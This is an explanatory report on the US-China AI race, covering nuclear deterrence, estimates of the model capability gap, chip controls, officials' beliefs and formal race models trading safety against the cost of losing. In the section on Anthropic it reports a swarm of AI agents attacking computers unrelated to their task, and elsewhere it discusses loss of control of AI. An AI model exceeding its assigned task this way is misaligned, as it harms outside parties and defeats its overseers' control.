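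If AI went from human-level to superintelligence within weeks or months, the follower might have no time for any of this. Winter-Levy accepts that this could change the answer, though he expects the leader to be slowed down by its armed forces, which would have to test equipment, rewrite plans and train people before attempting something that could destroy their country. He calls the time this would take "unknowable".

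Some of the fastest responses are also the most dangerous. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that a frightened country might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Either step would make a disarming attack less attractive, but it would also make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

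*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country that falls behind more time, which helps only if it can use that time to improve its AI and its forces. By that standard, China is probably safe, because it has its own AI industry and can respond to whatever the United States builds. Russia has a huge arsenal but little AI. The smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed. Britain, for example, has no land-based nuclear weapons and often only one submarine on patrol, so the country leading in AI would have far fewer targets to find there than in Russia.

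### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

Even if a country's nuclear weapons survived, they might not protect much beyond its own territory. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion but would lose "the power to police the globe". It could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, for example, because Americans wouldn't accept the destruction of their cities to stop it. In disputes like these, the side with the stronger conventional forces usually gets its way.

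That is roughly the position Britain and France have been in since the 1950s, though Americans might call it a disaster. The result could be bad for other countries. Goldstein and Salib expect the winner to start more proxy wars, since it could win them without attacking a nuclear power directly.

The leading country might also take what it wanted one piece at a time, a tactic often called salami-slicing. Suppose the follower would risk nuclear war only to protect something worth ten points to it, and the leading country makes ten demands worth one point each. No single demand is worth a war, but after the tenth the follower has lost all ten points. The follower's best response is to treat an early demand, say the third, as a threat to everything at stake, and it may do so without warning. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes that this makes the tactic risky, since pride or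 domestic politics may determine which demand the follower will fight over.

Such pressure has not worked well in the past. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth. Neither advantage has given Washington control over what those governments care about most. Cyberattacks and propaganda have worked no better against nuclear powers.

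AI could break the pattern if it made one economy grow so much faster than the others that it no longer needed to trade with them, or if it became extremely persuasive. The forum essay suggests that Russia could then collapse as the Soviet Union did in 1991, despite its tens of thousands of warheads. However, the Soviet Union also had deep internal problems, and Russia kept its independence and its arsenal. North Korea's government has survived for decades despite poverty and isolation. A country with a large lead in AI may be able to impoverish a nuclear power, but ruling one is much harder.

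The effect of AI persuasion is harder to judge. Fearon thinks AI propaganda is more likely to spread distrust than to make a whole population believe what the leader wants. According to the essay, people will probably be vulnerable to AI persuasion on their own, but less so if they have AI advisers they trust. A country well behind in AI might have to get those advisers from its rival.

### Countries without nuclear weapons

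Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so the outcome of a conflict with an AI leader would still depend on relative military strength. Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces better at taking territory from such countries, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the second player cannot retaliate, an assumption that fits these countries much better than it fits China or the United States.

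A country that fell behind in AI wouldn't necessarily be easy to conquer. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers once both have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and more accurate weapons can find them. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used drones to stall a much larger nuclear power. But it has had a lot of foreign help, and a country with no access to good AI couldn't count on the same advantage.

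Allies of a nuclear power have some protection, but that protection depends on who leads in AI. If the United States fell behind China, Japan would have to rely on a protector with weaker conventional forces, whose nuclear threats would be least believable in disputes over distant territory. If the United States led, Japan would be safer from China but more dependent on Washington.

Some of these governments might decide to build nuclear weapons themselves. Fearon thinks AGI could make this easier and so increase the number of nuclear states. But a new nuclear power would need weapons that could survive an attack, and would have to build them while the country leading in AI was looking for them.

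## How large and how lasting are leads in AI so far?

A country benefits from leading in AI only if its lead lasts long enough to use. So far, no country or company has held a large lead for long. In 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and no American company is far ahead of the others. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top position on an index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, switched between OpenAI and Google four times.

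### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into one score. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compared closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed by an average of four months and eight points.

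Those two figures are slightly inconsistent. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier, meaning the best models available at any time, gains 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains why such estimates vary. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The lag is eight months counting from GPT-5 and five counting from Gemini. Scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's best models and measure the distance between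 the lines. Even then the scores are rough, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is about nine months of progress.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, fits lines of this kind, and put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. It treats models like students and test tasks like exam questions. From all the results together, it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that a model solves a task with probability

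*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, which companies would find hard to train for. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek tied at 96 per cent on a published high-school mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44. CAISI's estimate is more believable than one based on tests the developer picked, even though CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead.

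The next Chinese model CAISI tested lagged by less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Z.ai released in June, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from December overall and matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February in hacking, so it was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

### Measuring it in scores

Comparisons of scores make the gap look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual survey of AI put the American lead over China at 2.7 per cent, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Business Today (2026) quotes the survey's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed".

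*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. Stanford's figure is for March, and the gap almost certainly didn't triple between March and May, so these estimates must use different measures.

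A percentage difference in scores is hard to interpret. Scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy, as with the mathematics contest. With ratings, the percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Earlier editions of Stanford's survey compared the two countries on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. If the best models are rated about 1,500, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56 per cent of votes. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing that share.

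Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much a measured lead depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

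*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills. In an attack on a simulated company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser's software, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, but hacking skill matters more in a conflict than the ability to give answers people like.

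Kimi K3 also fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on one widely used index, behind newer models from four American companies, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
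| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Business Today, on Stanford's survey | Best American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models, June 2026 | 6 per cent |

Going by the estimates in months, Chinese models still trail American ones, but the gap is not widening. If the lag has stayed in roughly the same range for three years, the two countries' models have improved at about the same rate.

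### Models the public can't use

Most of these comparisons cover only models that companies have released, and the best model may still be private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected users because of its hacking ability. An online forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, points out that Anthropic already had Mythos in February. Kimi K2.6 looked about two months behind the best public American models when it came out, but the commenter put the true gap at about six months.

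CAISI's results suggest that private models can add a lot to a lead in some fields and little in others. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, the best public American model 41 and GLM-5.2 21. On the private programming test, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent and the already public GPT-5.5 scored 78. Chinese companies may also have better models than they release. Public comparisons will be least reliable when they matter most, because a company that thought it was close to a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best model private.

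Keeping Mythos Preview private delayed wide access to similar capabilities by only a few months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from September, reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could also build complete software exploits without human help. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the same model six to seven months behind the best closed models, which would make it slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. The delay was still useful, because security teams with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar models became widely available.

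### How followers catch up

Followers learn from published research, though the leading companies publish less than before. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's survey, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Staff also take unpublished know-how with them when they change jobs. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent. That leaves more of this knowledge in other countries, though the figure doesn't measure how much of it is in China.

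A follower can also download an open-weight model and improve it instead of starting from nothing. Because the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, this probably helps third countries more than it helps China. A country with no leading AI company, such as Brazil, can run models a few months behind the frontier if it has enough chips. But such a country depends on foreign companies continuing to release their models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

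The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer sends the leader's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. The committee accuses Chinese developers of doing it through fraudulent accounts, and The Decoder reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Kimi K3's weak hacking results are consistent with that accusation, but Moonshot may have trained the model mainly for other things.

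Distillation probably doesn't explain all of China's progress. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had trouble copying its answers to train GLM-5.3, though it could have learned from other American models. Distillation works only while outsiders can use the leader's model, so followers would have much less to copy if American companies stopped selling access to their best models.

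In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the researcher Lennart Heim and the historian Chris Miller discuss whether espionage could make American controls on chip exports obsolete. Stealing a model probably wouldn't make the controls entirely obsolete, because the thief would still need chips to run it.

### What could widen the gap

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

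China will struggle to make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. By then, Epoch AI calculates, Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, a hundredfold difference in total. It also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and buggy, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

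More chips help a country train better models and run more copies of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models in 2025 but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times as many chips, that country could put seven times as many AI agents to work on research or weapons design, an advantage that comparing the models alone would not show.

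So far, an enormous advantage in chips has produced a lead of only months. This must be partly because repeating a discovery takes fewer resources than making it. Smuggling has also helped China. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power, though the true number of chips could be less than half or more than twice that.

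American policy could narrow or widen the gap. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

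AI that does AI research could widen the gap, since a company can use its best model for research before anyone else can buy or copy it. Every gap measured so far comes from a period when people directed most of the research and companies usually sold their best models soon after finishing them. The short gaps are good evidence that AI spreads within months under those conditions, but not of how fast it would spread during an intelligence explosion, when the leader might share nothing. Even an unchanged lag of seven months would matter far more if capability were doubling every month instead of every year.

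### Leading in models and leading in use

A country can get more out of its models than a rival with slightly better ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on China's industry and the government's priorities have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. One is efficiency. Bloomberg's analysts think Chinese firms may be giving up some performance to save computing power, and DW attributes their preference for "good enough" open models to American chip controls. Another is robotics, where The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate.

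American companies have adopted Chinese models too. The House committee questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. But the price advantage may be smaller among the most capable models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, slightly less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

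Revenue is more concentrated than capability. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Being a few months behind seems to cost a company most of the revenue, perhaps because customers with difficult work will pay for the best model, or because Chinese firms charge little and give so much away. Revenue is the closest AI has come to a winner-take-all contest, though two companies lead rather than one.

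*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by RAND, builds on earlier work that divides the competition between nations into five events: developing AGI, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the global AI market, using AI for military power, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson describes reaching advanced AI as a sprint and putting it to use as the marathon that follows. Accidents and disruption will reduce the benefits, so a country that loses the sprint but manages the risks better could eventually come out ahead.

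Suppose the winner of the sprint gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 a year to accidents. Its rival starts a year later, also gains 100 a year, but loses only 20. Four years after the winner started, each has a net gain of 240, and after that the rival is ahead.

Winning the first event in AI might make the winner stronger in the second, unlike in an athletic pentathlon, because a better model could help its owner design weapons, expand its economy and perhaps even prevent accidents. Jackson's argument also depends on the winner of the sprint letting the marathon go ahead. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could stop its rival long before the four years were up.

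## Who believes that the first to advanced AI takes everything?

If a government believes that the winner of the AI race will take everything, it will act on that belief, whether or not the belief is true. Many American officials and AI executives talk as if they believe it. But they use "winning" in two senses, which imply very different things for the country that comes second.

Winning the AI race can mean building AGI first, gaining a decisive strategic advantage and keeping it, or it can mean being the country whose chips, models and software the rest of the world uses. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the first view spread among Biden administration officials after ChatGPT came out in 2022, along with the ideas that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. The second has more support under President Trump. His former AI adviser David Sacks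 said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

If the first country to reach advanced AI takes everything, the second gets almost nothing. But if winning only means selling the most technology, the loser gives up revenue and influence. Most European countries already depend on American operating systems and cloud services, which costs them money and gives Washington leverage, because a supplier can cut off its customers. They are still independent, though, and could switch suppliers slowly and at some expense.

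The two beliefs lead to different policies on chips. Someone who expects AGI to bring lasting dominance has a strong reason to keep advanced chips out of China. Someone who wants the world to use American technology might prefer to sell them. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. What a government sells to its rival is probably better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches are, and the Trump administration has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

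### What American officials fear

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison with the atomic bomb suggests that the loser would be at the winner's mercy, though the commissioners didn't explain in the recommendation what would happen to a country that lost.

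Most of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan fits the second belief, although its opening declaration that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI sounds like the first. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and wide use of American technology abroad. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The loser would be poorer and weaker and would follow another country's standards, which is far less severe than conquest.

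President Trump has been less specific. When a journalist asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two weeks later he pressed for keeping the lead at a White House dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Trump pushes US to win AI race in meeting with Anthropic CEO* (Sorace, 2026). Trump's slogan is consistent with either belief and leaves open what happens to the loser.

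His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been much clearer. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow". Sina Finance's *美财长急了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same remarks, adds that he thought not even a $1.5 trillion defence budget and a missile shield could protect the United States.

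An official could hardly state the first belief more plainly. But what protects the United States from China's nuclear weapons is mainly its ability to retaliate, rather than its budget or missile shield. Nothing else would matter only if Chinese AI could find America's missile submarines or stop their missiles, and Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether any AI could do that. Bessent also had a domestic audience, and Sina Finance mentions analysts who thought he was answering Americans who oppose new data centres.

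By November Bessent was describing a dialogue with China on advanced AI. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the two governments will exchange methods for testing models and communicate about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development. This suggests that he expects China to remain worth negotiating with, though it is consistent with his warning, since two rivals can both fear an accident.

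Other officials describe a fairly ordinary defeat in terms that sound absolute. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* cites senior State Department official Jacob Helberg's view that the winner will have the strongest military and economy. The United States has arguably had both for decades, and China grew rich and powerful in second place.

### Anthropic's two futures

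Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two possible outcomes of the competition. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, and its AI companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. Washington has more leverage over Beijing on trade and the rules for AI. China would be much weaker than it hoped but still an independent power.

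In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts them faster in its economy and army, its hackers get further into critical infrastructure around the world, and its cheap data centres spread through poorer countries. Authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression.

The scenario Anthropic warns about is near-parity, with American models still slightly ahead, by about as much as most estimates find today. Anthropic wants the United States to be well ahead, which is a more demanding standard than the one Britain, France and China applied to nuclear weapons.

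The journalist Sebastian Mallaby takes nearly the opposite view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. He suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilising, because the United States dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war while it had a monopoly. His example is weaker than it sounds, because the United States dropped those bombs near the end of a war and then kept its monopoly for four years without using another.

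Anthropic doesn't quite believe that the first to advanced AI takes everything. It objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line at which one side wins for good. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability while AI disrupts the economy. A country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by using them better.

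However, two of its other claims point towards lasting dominance. One is that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms and eventually AI that helps build its successor. The other is that a government can put a new AI capability into military use in weeks, not years. That may be true of hacking tools or the software in existing drones, but it can't be true of anything that needs new factories.

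*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a post in the ChinAI newsletter, compares Anthropic's confidence on these matters to religious dogma. The company also has a commercial interest, because tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. But self-interest doesn't explain why its chief executive called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

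Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. He thinks one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

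Amodei's fear of coming second limits how far he would slow down. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slowed further, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and might lose control of their AI. Even if those projects kept control, he writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. On this reasoning, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of extra safety work. To get the year or two he wants without an agreement with China, the United States would need roughly the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic's paper recommends.

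Bauschard, who teaches debate, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says the rest of the argument is missing steps. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, so a better model doesn't by itself produce an army of them. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to explain which capability it involves, how long it would last and whether it could defeat American countermeasures. Fearon's point also applies to Amodei's example, since even very good drones don't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

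According to Transformer, Amodei also proposed in a 2024 essay that democracies use their lead in AI to offer authoritarian countries a choice. Those countries could adopt liberal democracy and share in the benefits of AI, or face a superior military. A Chinese leader who took this seriously would conclude that losing the race could end Communist Party rule.

### China's plans for AI

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. China's later plans are mainly about using AI. The State Council's AI+ initiative, issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer notes that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change.

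The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an American who reads it in a Chinese plan may picture a far more ambitious goal than the official who wrote it had in mind.

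China's government still worries about losing the AI race, even though it compares AI to electricity. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them. They can want this without believing that the first country to reach AGI will rule the others.

A secret AGI programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. But Transformer points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a large state-led programme would need. China has far less computing power than the United States, so leaving it spread among many companies would be a strange choice if the government were racing to build AGI.

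The best evidence on the other side is that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. They have much less money for it than American companies do. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This gap may reflect the Chinese companies' ability to raise money more than their ambitions. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI must first be able to act in the physical world.

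Chinese companies' ambitions would matter even if their government never adopted them. OpenAI set out to build AGI years before Washington took the idea seriously. If a Chinese company succeeded, Beijing could take control of its model without having planned to race. So while the public record gives little sign that China's leaders hold the winner-take-all belief, it is weaker evidence that China won't reach AGI first.

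### Who gains from the race story?

Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

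American companies have long found the story of a race with China useful. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing claimed it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules on training data.

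People also cite China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must restrict chip exports to stay ahead, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. A government can't learn much about how large the threat is from an argument used to support both policies.

Still, a company's warning may be correct even if the company profits from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's more worrying claim is that the story could be self-fulfilling. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the United States published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

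Suppose China's leaders would start a crash programme if they thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the United States was seeking permanent dominance. They put the chance at 20 per cent at first, but American speeches raise their estimate to 40 per cent, so they start the programme. American officials then cite the programme as proof that they were right.

The original Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI race. The United States feared a German atomic bomb, but Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued, and after Hiroshima Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority, so an effort meant to beat Germany helped speed up an arms race with the Soviet Union.

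### Insuring against an unlikely defeat

A defence planner can accept most of this criticism and still want to race, because planners routinely prepare for attacks they think unlikely. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival could gain permanent dominance, and that outcome would be a thousand times worse than a bad year for the economy, the expected loss equals 50 bad years. Spending heavily to prevent it could be sensible even for someone who thinks it very unlikely.

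But the same reasoning applies to loss of control. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would be foolish to ignore that danger even if the fear is probably unfounded. Suppose a rival's dominance and loss of control are equally bad, and each has a 5 per cent chance of happening. If racing cuts the chance of a rival's dominance to 2 per cent but doubles the chance of losing control to 10 per cent, the total risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent.

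An American crash programme might make a Chinese one more likely, which could cancel out the fall from 5 per cent to 2. Insuring a house, by contrast, makes a fire more likely only if the owner becomes careless. The case for insurance is therefore stronger for precautions that don't threaten anyone, such as protecting American models from theft and watching for signs that China has begun to concentrate its chips.

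## How does the expected cost of losing change the way states race?

The worse a country expects second place to be, the more risk of losing control of its AI it should accept to avoid coming second. Suppose a country would certainly lose the race if it took every precaution and certainly win if it cut corners, and that it values its own safe victory at 1 and a loss of control at 0. If it values its rival's safe victory at 0.9, it should cut corners only if doing so adds less than a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it values that victory at 0.2, it should accept any added risk below 80 per cent.

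Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could reason this way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Real races are less certain, since cutting corners improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it, and the rival can do it too. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races. In these models, a race is generally more dangerous the worse it is to come second, but fear of a shared disaster can slow the race in only some of them.

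### Enmity and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that several later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

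In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. They call *e* enmity, but a state that bears its rival no ill will also has a high *e* if it expects the winner to dominate it. When *e* is 1, the race is winner-take-all.

Suppose the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

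*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level. The table below uses the model's formulas for two teams and μ = 0.5.

| Enmity | Second-place payoff | Risk of disaster if nobody knows how capable the teams are | Risk of disaster if everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0% | 42% |

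More competitors make matters worse. With five teams instead of two, the 50 per cent risk in the middle row becomes 80 per cent.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the risk depends on the leader's margin. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of building a safe AI. If the follower stays behind, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the loss from coming second. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without being overtaken.

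A leader with a margin of 0.3 can therefore maintain a safety level of up to 0.3 at enmity 1, but up to 0.6 at enmity 0.5. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead fits the case where coming second is as bad as a disaster. If coming second is less bad than a disaster, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because a follower would have to take more risk to overtake it than winning is worth.

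Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). People who think a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive expect that kind of race.

### The follower who might still win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. Waiting makes deployment safer, but the rival may win in the meantime. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster.

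Suppose the two states are level, and a cautious attempt to deploy has a 9 per cent chance of winning the race and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both wait until they have mastered the technology, each has an even chance of losing, and so an expected loss of *e*/2, where *e* is enmity. An attempt now would settle the race in 10 per cent of cases, which reduces that expected loss by 0.05*e* but adds an expected loss of 0.01 from disaster. Both states therefore do better to wait when enmity is below 0.2, but each has a reason to try early when it is higher.

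In this model, raising enmity never makes the race safer, while other changes can make it safer or more dangerous. For instance, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high, a follower with technology that might just work gambles on it. Once the follower catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the risk falls. A follower too far behind to have a realistic chance doesn't gamble.

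The expected cost of losing complicates Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Such a lead might discourage China from cutting corners by leaving it too far behind to win that way. But if Chinese leaders thought that losing would end Communist Party rule and that a rushed system could still win, a longer lead could make them more reckless.

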